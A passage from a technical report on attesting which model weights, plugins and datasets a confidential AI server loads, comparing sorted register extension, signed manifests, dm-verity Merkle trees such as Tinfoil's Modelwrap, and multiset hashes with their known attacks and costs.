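Sorting by digest suits weight shards, because each safetensors file contains the names of its tensors. Sorting this way is unsafe for files whose names determine how the server uses them. If a model had one prompt template for doctors and another for the public, an attacker could swap their names without changing the final register value. Sorting by name would reveal the swap, but not a renaming that left the order unchanged. To detect any renaming, the writer has to extend the register with a hash of each path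 and digest together.

### Precedents in boot software

Boot software has used fixed orders for some time, usually without parallel loading. GRUB reads small files that each describe a bootable system, and measures them into PCR 9. In *blscfg*, a patch of 14 April 2025, Chang (2025) changed the order because GRUB had been reading the files as the filesystem listed them, which he called "inherently unpredictable and unreliable". GRUB now sorts the file names into a list before it reads any of the files. If a name appears twice, the code drops the second occurrence, which is safe here because GRUB reads only the entries left in the list.

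Unified kernel images use a written list, instead of sorting, to set the order of measurements. Each image combines the Linux kernel, its settings and its early startup files in one file with named sections. UAPI Group's *UAPI.5 Unified Kernel Image*, a shared specification for Linux systems, sets the order in which the boot program measures the sections into PCR 11, beginning with the kernel. The program extends the register twice for each section, once for the name and once for the contents. It skips the section that holds signatures over the expected register value, since a value can't depend on its own signature.

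A fuller edition, UAPI Group's *UAPI.5 Unified Kernel Images (UKI)*, states that the order will never change and that new sections will go at the end. In Debian's *uki.h*, a comment beside the list reads "PLEASE DO NOT REORDER!" Because the order is fixed, an experimental systemd tool can calculate the expected PCR 11 values in advance and sign them.

Administrators can supplement these images with add-ons, separate signed files that supply extra kernel options or other resources. systemd-stub, the boot program inside the image, sorts the add-ons by file name so that the same set always produces the same measurements in PCR 12. An add-on's signature doesn't cover its file name, so an attacker who can write to the boot partition could reorder signed add-ons by renaming them, which can change the effect of some kernel options. The attack also changes PCR 12, so the systemd documentation recommends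 checking that register through an attestation service.

The same risk exists for a model server that sorts its plugins by name. A verifier with one fixed reference value would detect the renaming, but one that replays the log and accepts any order would not. The measured order can differ from the order in which things take effect, as long as a rule connects the two. For example, systemd-stub passes add-ons with processor updates to the kernel in reverse order because the kernel stops at the first file that matches.

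The closest precedent for shards comes from encrypted disks. *Protecting against rogue devices in openSUSE with Full Disk Encryption* (Planas, 2025) describes an attack in which someone replaces a computer's disk with another that has the same identifier. To detect this, the computer extends PCR 15 with a value derived from each disk's secret key, and a service stops the boot if the result doesn't match a prediction. A computer with three encrypted disks could produce six valid results, depending on the order in which they open, so a second service fixes that order.

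The disks themselves don't require that order. In the mailing-list discussion *DOSing the TPM to leak the rootfs encryption key*, aplanas (2025) called the ordering service ugly and thought it would be unnecessary if systemd could request a quote and look for the expected measurement in the event log.

### Measuring code before running it

Sorted extension creates a delay between hashing an artifact and recording its digest in the register. A loader that runs the artifact during this delay breaks measured boot's rule of measuring each component before running it.

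The loader can copy weights to GPU memory while their digests are still in the buffer, as long as the server answers no requests until the writer has finished extending the digests. This works because weights have no effect until the serving program computes with them. It assumes the weights are in a format that can't contain code, such as safetensors.

Plugins are different because they run code, which may change a digest before it is extended. Suppose A, B and C are plugins and an attacker has replaced C with a version whose digest is 60. The loader hashes C first and runs it immediately, but holds its digest until those of A and B have been extended. If C runs in the same process as the writer, it can change the held digest from 60 to 73, the digest of the genuine plugin. The register then ends on 58, and the log matches it. If the loader had extended a real register with C's digest before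 running C, C could not have removed that digest.

The loader should therefore hash all the plugins and extend the register with all their digests before running any of them. With a buffer, it could instead run each plugin as soon as that plugin's digest was in the register. A rogue plugin could still tamper with the digests that come after its own, but the register would already have recorded its digest. Waiting for all of them is safer, because an approved plugin may have a security flaw that an attacker can exploit.

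This requirement rules out sorted extension for several kinds of loader, unless the developer changes them:

- A loader that runs one plugin to find out which others it needs. It would have to work out the complete list first, for example from the packages' metadata.
- A loader that opens each pickle file as soon as it has hashed it, since opening the file may run code. It can hash the raw bytes in parallel but must extend every digest before it opens any file.
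- An agent program that starts local tool servers before measuring their code. The tool lists they return can wait for sorting, but the digests of the server programs can't.
- Linux's IMA, which measures files when programs open them. It can't know which file will come next, so it would have to hold up a program while waiting for a file that nobody may ever open.
- A server that loads adapters when customers ask for them. Sorting can cover only the adapters it loads at startup.

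Delays can also give outside attackers an opening. The prototype in *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* can't reach its cryptographic card until the network is available. Until then, its driver stores measurements in memory, and later sends them in the order they arrived. In the tests, the card had processed them all after about 30 seconds. The paper says this may leave a period of vulnerability and suggests using another connection to send the measurements before the network starts. A model server can similarly refuse network connections until its writer has finished.

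A file on disk may also change while its digest waits to be extended. The loader can avoid using the changed file by keeping the bytes it hashed and loading the model from them, instead of reading the file again. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) compared the two methods. The median loading time was 6.17 seconds from verified bytes and 5.62 seconds from file paths. Startup took about 8% longer with verified bytes, but the 95% interval ran from 10% shorter to 30% longer, so the method may add no time. For a two-terabyte model, finding enough memory is the harder problem, unless the loader moves each shard to the GPUs as soon as it has hashed it.

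### Giving artifacts their own registers

The order of extensions matters only within a register. Lacko and Švenda point out in *TPMSpy* (2026) that swapping two measurements that go to different PCRs leaves both values unchanged. If A, B and C each had their own toy register, the registers would end on 17, 45 and 73 whichever shard finished first. But the registers would no longer show whether A came before B, so separate registers work only for artifacts whose order doesn't matter.

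Hardware doesn't have enough registers to give every shard its own. On TDX, only RTMR[3] is normally free for applications. On a TPM, the UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* already lists a use for every PCR open to the operating system. Some components have to share a PCR, such as PCR 11, and systemd runs them in a set order to keep the resulting value predictable.

*Measured Boot, Secure Attestation & co, with systemd* (Poettering, 2024) proposed making additional registers from the TPM's general-purpose memory. The TPM can set aside a small slot of this memory, called an NV index, that software can change only by extending it. systemd calls these slots NvPCRs, and Poettering noted that there would still be too few for everyone.

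An NvPCR needs more protection than an ordinary PCR because anyone with access to the TPM can delete the slot and recreate it with a value of zero. To stop software from erasing measurements this way, systemd allows the first write to a slot only during early startup and records a hash of the slot's settings in PCR 9. An attacker who recreates the slot later can't make that first write, and changing the settings to allow it would change the hash.

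The TPM's memory is also limited. Each NvPCR has a priority, and if the TPM runs out of space, systemd skips the least important ones. A register that changes many times after each start should be in the TPM's working memory, because frequent writes wear out its permanent storage. Physical TPMs usually have less working memory than permanent storage, so a separate NvPCR for each of 400 shards is unrealistic.

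A few extra registers can still be useful, such as one each for weights, plugins and tools, or one for each GPU process. If each GPU process has its own register and always loads the same files in the same order, the register's final value is fixed and the processes don't have to take turns. The verifier then needs signed values for all the registers. An ordinary TPM quote covers only the PCRs, so NvPCRs require a separate signed statement.

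Separate registers can also keep unpredictable events away from predictable ones. For example, systemd records logins in a separate NvPCR, whose value its documentation calls "inherently dynamic". Fixing the order of logins would make some users wait. The separate register keeps logins from changing any register that an administrator uses for sealing, though its own value remains unpredictable. A model server could likewise record adapters loaded on request in one register and startup files in another.

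### Adding or updating an artifact

Any change to a set of files changes the final value. If a new version of shard B has the digest 80 instead of 45, the toy register goes through 17 and 30 and ends on 62. The publisher doesn't have to hash A and C again, because their digests haven't changed, and repeating 400 short extensions in software takes almost no time. Adding a shard at the end takes only one more extension. A fourth shard with the digest 9 takes the register from 58 to 82.

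Many publishers include the total number of shards in each file name, as in `model-00001-of-00030.safetensors`, so adding one shard changes every name. The order stays the same, but if the register covers names as well as contents, every value the writer adds to it will be different.

Distributing the new reference value takes more work than calculating it. Verifiers have to accept both 58 and 62 while the operator updates the servers, and then stop accepting 58 so that an attacker can't bring back the old shard. Key policies need the same change. A fixed order lets the server calculate the next value and seal secrets to it before restarting. Planas describes openSUSE doing this when it updates a kernel or boot loader. If the prediction is wrong, the user has to type a password.

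Optional artifacts multiply the number of reference values even when the order is fixed. A server that may load any selection of five plugins has 32 possible final values with sorted extension, one for each selection. Without sorting, it would have 326. A verifier can easily store 32 values, but 20 optional plugins would produce more than a million. If the plugins share a register with the weights, each new version of the model also requires a new value for every selection of plugins.

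## Committing to the whole set with one digest

Sorted extension adds each file's digest to the register separately. A loader can instead list all the digests in a manifest, hash the manifest and extend the register once with the result. With only one extension, there is no order to vary, so the final value depends only on the manifest, and sealing and exact-match key release work again.

### Building a manifest

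The loader builds the manifest in five steps:

1. List every file the model needs.
2. For each file, record the path relative to the model's directory, the size and the digest.
3. Sort the entries by path, using the rules for sorted extension.
4. Write the entries in an encoding that the publisher and the server have agreed on.
5. Hash the resulting bytes and extend the register with that digest.

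The digests alone are enough to detect altered contents. The sizes are useful because a server can reject an incomplete download without hashing it.

For the toy model, with made-up sizes, the manifest looks like this:

| Shard | Size in gigabytes | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 17 (A) |
| 2 | 5 | 45 (B) |
| 3 | 2 | 73 (C) |

A toy hash can process these nine numbers row by row. It starts at 0, and for each number it multiplies the running value by 5, adds the number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The running values are 1, 10, 67, 34, 74, 11, 58, 90 and finally 18. Extending the empty register with 18 gives 3 × 0 + 18 = 18.

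If the shards finish in the order C, A, B, the loader fills in the third row first, then the first and the second. It hashes the manifest only when all the rows are full, so the register ends on 18 for all six finishing orders. If the rogue shard with digest 60 replaces C, the last step gives 5 × 90 + 60 = 510, and the register ends on the remainder, 5.

### Encoding faults

A bad encoding can give two different manifests the same bytes, which lets an attacker swap one for the other. It can also give one manifest different bytes on two machines, which makes the verifier reject an honest server.

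The first fault comes from joining fields ambiguously. Without separators, the path `part-1` with size 25 and the path `part-12` with size 5 both become `part-125`. Even if each entry is on its own line, a file with a carefully chosen name could look like two entries, because a Linux file name can contain a line break. Writing the length of each field before the field removes the ambiguity.

JSON, a common text format for structured data, marks where each field begins and ends but allows the same data to be written in several ways. `{"path": "a", "size": 5}` and `{"size": 5, "path": "a"}` mean the same thing but have different digests. Extra spaces also change the digest. The agreed encoding therefore has to fix the key order, spacing and number format.

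If the publisher distributes the manifest as a file, the server can hash the bytes it received and doesn't have to reproduce them. Duplicate keys are still a danger, because if an entry gives `digest` twice, one program may keep the first value and another the last. The publisher's checking tool and the server's loader could then approve different files from identical bytes. A loader should reject a manifest with duplicate keys.

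Absolute paths cause false alarms if two servers keep the model in different directories. Stray files also cause them, such as those in a hidden cache directory that a download tool leaves among the weights. Telling the program to ignore certain files solves the stray-file problem, but an overly broad rule can leave out a file that the loader uses. It is safer if the loader opens only the files in the manifest.

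### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for signed manifests, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that an OMS signature file lists every file in the model with its digest, and that one signature covers the whole list. The signature is a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to change or repackage the model.

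The software for creating and checking these signatures comes from Sigstore, an OpenSSF project for signing software. The latest version as of May 2026 was Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released on 10 October 2025.

By default, the software hashes whole files with SHA-256, according to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. It can also split each file into one-gigabyte pieces and list a digest for each, which lets several processor cores work on one large file but makes the manifest longer. A two-terabyte model in 400 shards would have 2,000 entries instead of 400. Splitting has no effect with BLAKE3, another supported hash function, because BLAKE3 already works in parallel. The signer and the verifier must use the same settings because whole files and pieces produce different lists for the same model.

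The software sorts the entries by file name, joins their digests and hashes the result with SHA-256 to get one root digest for the model. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a proposal by ralphbean on the project's GitHub page, describes the root digest as the subject of the signed statement, but the package's README describes the subject as the list of paths and digests.

An operator can extend a register with either the root digest or a hash of the whole signed statement. The root digest covers the files' contents and order but not their names, so renaming files without changing their order doesn't change it. The hash of the signed statement also covers the names.

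The software ignores Git's files and, by default, rejects symbolic links, which could lead outside the model's directory. Since version 1.1.0, it also records which files the signer ignored so the verifier can ignore them too, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. The same version added an option to ignore any file that the signature doesn't list. This prevents false alarms from stray caches, but an attacker could add an unsigned shard. A program that loads every file matching a pattern, as vLLM can when a model has no index, would load the unsigned shard.

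A valid signature shows who approved the files, but it doesn't show that a particular server loaded them. To show that, the hardware's signed evidence has to include the manifest's digest, which can be added before or after the server loads the files.

### Hashing first or committing first

In the first design, the loader hashes everything, builds a manifest and extends the register with the manifest's digest. The loader needs no list of approved files because it only reports what it loaded, and the verifier decides whether that is acceptable.

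In the second design, the loader starts with an approved manifest and extends the register before it reads any shard:

```
extend(register, H(manifest))
for each shard that arrives, in any order:
    if its path is not in manifest: stop
    if H(shard) != manifest[path].digest: stop
    load(shard)
```

If someone replaces shard C with the rogue shard, a loader that hashes first ends with 5 in the toy register, and the verifier rejects the server. A loader that commits first puts 18 in the register before it finds that 60 doesn't match 73, and the 18 remains there after the loader stops.

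| | Hash, then commit | Commit, then check |
|---|---|---|
| What the register shows | Which files the loader hashed | Which files the loader may use |
| When the register has its final value | After the loader hashes the last file | Before the loader reads the first file |
| When the server can start answering | After the last file and the extension | When the files it needs have passed |
| Effect of an altered shard | The final value changes | Loading stops |
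| What compares the files with the approved ones | The verifier | The loader or the kernel |

Committing first lets a client check the server while the shards are still loading. The server doesn't start answering much sooner if every answer needs all the weights, but it can leave optional adapters unloaded until a customer requests them. If the weights are encrypted, committing first also gives the register its final value before the server requests the decryption key, so the key policy can require that value.

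However, the register can hold 18 even if the server has loaded nothing. A loader could skip the plugin that removes patients' names without changing the value. The verifier must rely on the loader to make sure every required file is loaded before it answers requests. The loader can also extend the register with an end marker once all the files have passed. With the earlier marker of 5, the toy register would move from 18 to 59, which is just as easy to publish in advance.

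Both designs need a trustworthy loader, which the verifier identifies from the boot registers. A loader that hashes first must hash the same bytes it loads. One that commits first must also compare the digests correctly and stop when they differ. Sigstore's model-signing software had a similar bug before version 1.0.1. According to its release notes, the command-line program could report that a signature had passed verification when it had failed. A startup script that relied on that result would have loaded an altered model, and the register would have held the approved value.

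*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that runs language models in a TDX virtual machine so that several parties can get answers from private data without seeing the data. At startup, the system computes one SHA-256 digest over the weights of the base model and its adapter. It signs this digest together with a random number from the verifier, and the verifier compares the digest with the one it expects. Later signed statements about individual answers refer back to this signed digest, so the server never has to hash the weights again.

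Hashing took between 58 and 65 seconds for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. If each weight takes up two bytes, an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 gigabytes, so the hashing speed was about 0.27 gigabytes a second. At that speed, a two-terabyte model would take about two hours. A manifest with a digest for each shard would let several workers hash shards in parallel.

If a party's private input is too large to keep in protected memory, the same system first commits to the input with a digest. It then checks each part it reads against that digest.

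### Merkle trees and dm-verity

A loader that hashes a shard and then reads it again from the host's disk may get different bytes the second time. Loading from the hashed bytes prevents this but takes a lot of memory. Checking small blocks as they arrive avoids both problems.

A Merkle tree makes such checks possible with one short commitment. It starts with a digest for each block, hashes these digests in groups, then hashes the results in groups, and continues until only one value is left, the root hash. Suppose four blocks have the digests 17, 45, 73 and 9, and the toy tree combines each pair as 3 × left + right, again keeping the remainder after dividing by 101:

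First pair: 3 × 17 + 45 = 96
Second pair: 3 × 73 + 9 = 228, which leaves 26
Root: 3 × 96 + 26 = 314, which leaves 11

To check the third block, a program hashes it and gets 73. It then uses two stored values, 9 and 96, to calculate 26 and then 11, which matches the root. If someone has changed the block so that its digest is 61, the program gets 91 and then 76 instead of 11. In either case, it doesn't have to read the other three blocks. The stored values need no protection, because with a real hash function nobody knows how to find false values that produce the right root.

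Duddu and He use Merkle trees for outputs and database records, but not for weights. When the system answers several parties at once, each party's question and answer become one leaf of a tree, and a single hardware-signed statement covers the root. With four parties, the third receives its own leaf, the fourth party's leaf and the combined hash of the first two. The third party can then confirm that the signed root includes its answer without seeing the other parties' answers. For the database, the owner publishes a root over all the records, and the server signs that root together with the number of records it scanned. This lets a verifier detect a skipped or substituted record.

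Linux can apply the same method to a disk with dm-verity, a part of the kernel that checks data as programs read it. Tinfoil (2026), which serves models from confidential virtual machines, explains how this works for weights. When the inference program reads from the disk, dm-verity fetches the block, hashes it and follows the tree up to the root hash that the kernel received at startup. The program gets the data if the result matches and a read error if it doesn't. The program needs no changes. Android phones have used dm-verity for their system partition since 2013.

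This is the commit-then-check design with the kernel as the checker. The root hash stays the same if the inference program reads shards in a different order, splits a shard among several threads or skips experts it doesn't need.

Real trees combine more digests at a time than the toy one. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks of 4,096 bytes, and a tree that combined digests in pairs would need 26 levels. Tinfoil's trees combine 128 at a time and need only four levels. Storing the tree adds about 0.8% to the model's size.

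A related kernel feature, fs-verity, builds a Merkle tree for each file rather than one for the whole disk. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* lists support for the ext4, f2fs and btrfs filesystems. Each file has its own digest, so a model in 400 shards would still need a manifest to combine the digests. The dm-verity root hash already covers the whole set, including the file names and disk layout.

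### Modelwrap

Tinfoil introduced Modelwrap in February 2026 to connect dm-verity's root hash to a server's hardware evidence. As the company describes it, the process runs as follows:

1. Modelwrap downloads a model from Hugging Face at one exact commit, a saved version of the repository. It checks the files against Hugging Face's checksums and puts the directory into a standard layout.
2. It writes the files into a disk image in EROFS, a read-only Linux filesystem.
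3. It builds a Merkle tree over the image and calculates the root hash.
4. The operator puts the root hash in a configuration file, which also specifies the containers to run, and publishes the file on GitHub.
5. The server starts with the SHA-256 digest of this file on the kernel's command line, which the hardware evidence covers.
6. During startup, the server checks the configuration file against that digest. It then mounts the model's disk image read-only under dm-verity and starts the inference program.
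7. The inference program loads the weights, and the kernel checks every read.

The February description puts the root hash directly on the command line, while Tinfoil's current documentation describes an extra step through the configuration file. In both versions, the weights affect the evidence before the server reads any of them, and the server doesn't extend a register for each shard.

The client obtains the hardware's signed report and a separate signed record of the measurements that the published release should produce. It compares the two, then confirms that its encrypted connection ends at the server that produced the report. Tinfoil runs caches that supply this material, but the client checks the signatures itself, so a cache can't forge a file, though it can withhold one.

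Anyone who wants to know that a root hash stands for a particular public model has to rebuild the disk image and compare. This works only if the same files always produce the same image, down to the last byte. File order, timestamps and the version of the packing program could all change it. Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) describes several measures against this:

- The packing program runs in a container that Tinfoil identifies by digest, with fixed versions of the tools that build the filesystem and the tree.
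- Modelwrap sets the hash function and block sizes explicitly, so a new default in a tool can't change them.
- dm-verity mixes an extra value, called a salt, into its hashes. Modelwrap derives the salt from the model's name and commit instead of choosing it at random.
- It derives the disk's identifiers from the model's name and commit too.

A user can also run the packing program outside the container, but the result then depends on the tools installed on that machine. Tinfoil numbers each combination of file layout and filesystem tools, and the configuration file can record this number so that people can still reproduce old images after the tools change.

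A dm-verity disk normally has a header containing the salt and the data size. On the server, Modelwrap ignores this header. It recalculates the salt from the model's attested identity and takes the size from the attested reference, so an attacker cannot affect the check by editing the header.

With a private model, outsiders can't rebuild the image, so they can confirm only that the server uses the same weights every time. They have to trust the owner about what those weights are.

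In Tinfoil's tests, building the image took 4 minutes and 5 seconds for a 183-gigabyte model and 13 minutes and 25 seconds for a 554-gigabyte one. An operator does this once per version, but dm-verity also slows every start. Reading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with it when none of the data was already in memory, so a five-minute load would take nine. The checks add no delay once the weights are in GPU memory. Tinfoil expects changes in Linux 6.19 to improve these reads by roughly 35%.

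The root hash proves which bytes the inference program can read from the disk, but the program could alter them afterwards. For example, it could compress the weights as it loads them, which saves memory but can make the answers worse. The root hash would not change, so a client who cares about this must also check the program and its settings in the configuration file.

### Changes that need a new digest

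A manifest or root hash identifies a model's files, so it changes when a publisher repackages 400 shards as 40 larger ones or converts them from .bin to safetensors, even if the weights are exactly the same. Verifiers would reject the repackaged model until they received the new digest. Modelwrap also derives its salt from the repository's name and commit, so its root hash changes when a commit only corrects the model's description or when the repository is copied to another name.

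A digest over individual tensors could stay the same after repackaging if it covered each tensor's name, shape, number format and values, with the tensors sorted by name. Sigstore mentions hashing tensors as a possible future feature, mainly for speed. A tensor-level digest would still change if someone converted the weights to a smaller number format, as it should, because the model would then contain different numbers.

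Like a register's final value, a single digest can't identify the file that caused a mismatch. If the digest should be 18 but the verifier receives 5, it also needs the server's manifest. It can hash the manifest, confirm that the result is 5, and compare it row by row with the approved manifest. The comparison shows that the third row has 60 instead of 73. A server that commits first can identify the file on its own because it checks each file separately. dm-verity detects the faulty block, but someone then has to work out which file contains it.

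If the publisher knows the optional plugins in advance, the approved manifest can list them all. With 20 optional plugins, the register then has one value whichever of them the server loads, compared with more than a million possible values under sorted extension. But the verifier can no longer tell from the value which plugins are running. If the loading order matters, the manifest has to state it and the loader has to follow it, because sorting the list by name only sets the order of its entries.

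A plugin or tool that the manifest doesn't list needs a new commitment. Tinfoil handles new weights with a new release, in which the operator prepares the new version, replaces the root hash in the configuration file and updates the server. This is too slow for an agent that adds tools while it runs.

The program can instead write an additional manifest for each addition and extend the register with it before using the added files. On the toy register, additions with the digests 30 and 40 take the value from 18 to 84 and then 90. If the second addition comes first, the register goes to 94 and then 9. The final value again depends on order, although with a handful of manifests instead of hundreds of shards, and the verifier again needs an event log to see which additions the server made.

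The commitment may not cover every file a server loads. Tinfoil lets customers attach encrypted disks that keep their contents between restarts, and the attestation doesn't cover those contents. The encryption detects ordinary tampering, but the host can replace the disk with an older copy. If a server loaded an adapter from such a disk, the host could restore an earlier version of the adapter without changing the root hash or the hardware evidence.

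## Hashes that ignore the order of their inputs

A loader can't hash a manifest until it has every file's digest. With a multiset hash, it can process each item as it arrives. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but the number of copies does. The loader updates one running value for each item, using an operation such as multiplication that gives the same result in any order, so it doesn't need to sort or store the items.

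For the toy shards, the running value can start at 1. The loader multiplies it by each digest and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101:

A, B, C: 17, then 58, then 93
C, A, B: 73, then 29, then 93

The other four orders also end on 93.

Clarke, Devadas and colleagues (2003), in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*, defined these functions. Anyone who knows the hashes of two collections must be able to combine them into the hash of both together:

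H(M ∪ N) = H(M) + H(N)

Here + stands for whatever operation the function uses. Eight workers can therefore each keep their own running value and combine the results at the end. For security, it must also be infeasible to find two different collections with the same hash.

Clarke and colleagues used multiset hashes to let a processor with little protected storage detect tampering in a large, unprotected memory. The processor keeps one hash of everything it writes and another of everything it reads, each item being an address, a value and a time stamp. After a final read of every address, the two hashes match only if the memory behaved correctly. The processor can't store a list of all those operations, and the reads don't come in the same order as the writes. Multiset hashes suit such cases, where the items are too numerous to list or arrive in random order.

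### Why XOR is unsafe

XOR takes the least computation of any operation that ignores order. It compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. XORing the same item in twice cancels it out. The toy digests 17, 45 and 73 combine to 117. If the server also measures the rogue shard, whose digest is 60, the value changes to 73, but measuring that shard again restores 117.

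The attacker doesn't need a repeat here, because 17 XOR 45 happens to be 60, so the rogue shard and C alone also give 117.

With 384-bit digests, such a coincidence practically never happens by chance, but an attacker can create one with linear algebra. Bellare and Micciancio, in *A New Paradigm for Collision-Free Hashing*, described the method in 1997. Applied to shards, it works like this:

1. The attacker alters the model as he likes, then makes two versions of each of 385 shards, perhaps differing only in the last digits of one weight.
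2. He calculates the XOR of all the first versions and notes which bits differ from the approved value.
3. For each shard, he works out which bits of the total would flip if he used the second version instead.
4. He looks for a set of switches that together flip exactly the bits that are wrong.

The last step is to solve 384 equations, one for each bit, with 385 yes-or-no unknowns, which a computer can do in moments. A solution exists at least half the time, and each additional shard halves the maximum chance of failure. With 400 shards, that chance is at most 1 in 65,536. Hashing each shard together with its position doesn't prevent the attack.

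### Addition and multiplication

Bellare and Micciancio wanted a hash that a program could update with little computation after a small change to a long message. Their method hashes each block together with its index, then combines the results with a commutative operation. To replace a block, the program removes the old block's contribution and adds the new one's. In place of XOR, they proposed multiplication, addition modulo a large number, and vector addition.

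Adding an item twice doesn't cancel it, but addition is safe only with very large numbers. Wagner's *A Generalized Birthday Problem* (2002) gives a fast way to pick one number from each of several lists so that they add up to a chosen total. With four lists of n-bit numbers, the attacker first combines the lists in pairs, keeping only sums that agree with the target in about a third of their bits, and then looks for two of these sums that together match the rest. This takes about 2^(n/3) steps, compared with about 2^(n/2) for earlier methods.

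More lists make the attack cheaper. One design for network-attached disks added hashes modulo 2^256. Wagner calculated that an attacker could construct a 128-block message with any desired hash in about 2^40 steps, and in 2^28 by also exploiting a quirk of the design. For k lists, where k is a power of two, the general cost is roughly:

k × 2^(n / (1 + log2 k))

If a loader added the SHA-384 digests of 400 shards modulo 2^384, then by this formula an attacker who varied 256 of them would need about 2^51 steps and a few petabytes of storage, which is within reach of a large organisation. The attacker wouldn't have to rehash five gigabytes for every attempt, because SHA-384 processes a file from start to end and the attacker could change only the last few bytes. With 30 shards, the attack would take about 2^81 steps.

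Wagner concluded that the modulus may need to be at least 1,600 bits long for an attack to take 2^80 steps. Tang, Sun and Gong (2025) still say his algorithm set the benchmark for attacks on this kind of hash.

Clarke and colleagues offered four constructions:

| Construction | Operation | Secret key | What must be hard for an attacker | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSet-XOR-Hash | XOR, plus a count of the items | Yes | Telling a keyed function from a random one | Two collections with repeated items can collide |
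| MSet-Add-Hash | Addition | Yes | Telling a keyed function from a random one | Checking requires the key |
| MSet-Mu-Hash | Multiplication in a finite field | No | Computing discrete logarithms | Slower arithmetic |
| MSet-VAdd-Hash | Addition of vectors | No | Finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions | Much longer hashes |

A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which division works, such as the whole numbers modulo a prime. Computing a discrete logarithm means finding x given only g and g^x. The two constructions without a key also assume that the ordinary hash function inside them behaves like a random function.

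The keyed constructions don't suit a published model, because every client checking the reference value would need the key, and anyone with the key could look for collisions.

The security of the multiplicative hash depends heavily on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. Bellare and Micciancio thought their hash might stay secure even if they became easy, since they knew of no attack. Wagner later showed that an attacker who could easily compute discrete logarithms could turn the products into sums and use Wagner's method on them.

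Vector addition is already in wide use. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes using a version, LtHash, to protect updates as they spread through the company's configuration system. *Securing Update Propagation with Homomorphic Hashing* (Lewi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calculates that its chosen settings give at least 200 bits of security.

### Randomly sampled datasets

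*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies multiset hashing to AI training data. It lets a company prove, without revealing the model or the data, that it fine-tuned a model on a particular dataset, for example. The system runs in a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in confidential mode, and its evidence covers both the virtual machine and the GPU.

If a dataset fits in the virtual machine's protected memory, the system loads it and computes an ordinary hash once. A larger dataset can be memory-mapped, meaning it stays on disk and the operating system fetches each record when the program needs it. The host controls the disk and could change a record at any time, so the system must measure each record when reading it.

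Training programs usually read records in random order. A hash chain, which works like a measurement register, would therefore give a different result on every run, and Chantasantitam and colleagues rejected it for this reason. They chose MSet-Mu-Hash instead:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

The product runs over the distinct records b. M_b is the number of times b occurs, and h maps a record to an element of the finite field. The system uses SHA-256 and a 2,048-bit prime.

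Before hashing a record, the system joins it to its index in the dataset. If the program asks for record 7 and the host returns record 12, the system hashes record 12 with index 7. That pair doesn't exist in the genuine dataset, so the product is wrong. Without the index, the host could rearrange the records without changing the product, and the order of training data can affect how fairly a model treats different groups. The random order in which the program reads the records still has no effect on the product, because the index is the record's place in the dataset.

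The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. For programs that read only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree. If a publisher has released only an ordinary hash of its dataset, the system can compute both that hash and the order-independent one, and attest that they come from the same data.

The design always uses an ordinary hash for models. It assumes that a model's weights fit in GPU memory, although Chantasantitam and colleagues note that multiset hashing could also cover memory-mapped weights.

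### What it costs

Measurement took longest relative to the work itself when the system calculated statistics, such as word frequencies, over the full BookCorpus dataset of 74 million records:

| | Memory-mapped | In memory |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 576.97 minutes | 339.16 minutes |
| Time without measurement | 331.73 minutes | 339.09 minutes |
| Measurement alone | 392.68 minutes | 3.06 seconds |
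| Memory used by the dataset | 4.33 GB | 5.47 GB |

The memory-mapped run took 245 minutes longer than its baseline. This increase is less than the measurement time because the program can fetch and measure some records while it processes others.

Multiset hashing took about 2.5 milliseconds per record in every test, mostly for arithmetic with 2,048-bit numbers. Calculating the statistics took only 3.75 milliseconds per record, so hashing added a lot to the total time. Training GPT-2, a small language model, took 43 milliseconds per record, and hashing added an overhead of 5.61%. Fine-tuning three larger models took 197 to 376 milliseconds per record, and the overhead was at most 2.27%.

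Chantasantitam and colleagues claim an overhead below 11% for common operations, which they list as training, fine-tuning, quantization, evaluation and chat sessions. However, they measured 11.24% when testing Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions and 11.39% for a session of 50 prompts with the same model, nearly all of it from ordinary hashing. These percentages are shares of the total time, including measurement, so a run for the BookCorpus statistics that took 74% longer than its baseline has an overhead of 42.5%.

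All the datasets were small enough to fit in the virtual machine's 128 gigabytes of memory, where measuring them took far less time. The tests therefore show the overhead of multiset hashing, but none used a dataset large enough to require it.

A version based on elliptic curves, which allow smaller numbers, cut the measurement overhead by 47.41%. Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend it only for public datasets because its running time depends on the data.

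### Using it for weight shards

Neither TDX registers nor PCRs can compute a multiset hash, so trusted software in the virtual machine has to keep the running value in ordinary memory, hash it to 48 bytes after the last shard and extend the register once. As with a manifest, the register then has the same final value for every loading order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead put their measurements in the quote's field for caller-chosen data.

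Until the software commits the running value, a rogue plugin in the same process can remove its own measurement. In the toy example, the rogue digest 60 changes the value from 93 to 25. Multiplying by 32 changes it back to 93, because 60 × 32 leaves a remainder of 1. A hardware register that multiplied its value by any number software supplied would have the same weakness. The ordinary extend operation doesn't, because nobody knows how to reverse the hash. A loader that uses a multiset hash must therefore commit the value before it runs any plugin.

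Each shard's entry should include its path as well as its digest, for the same reason that dataset records need an index.

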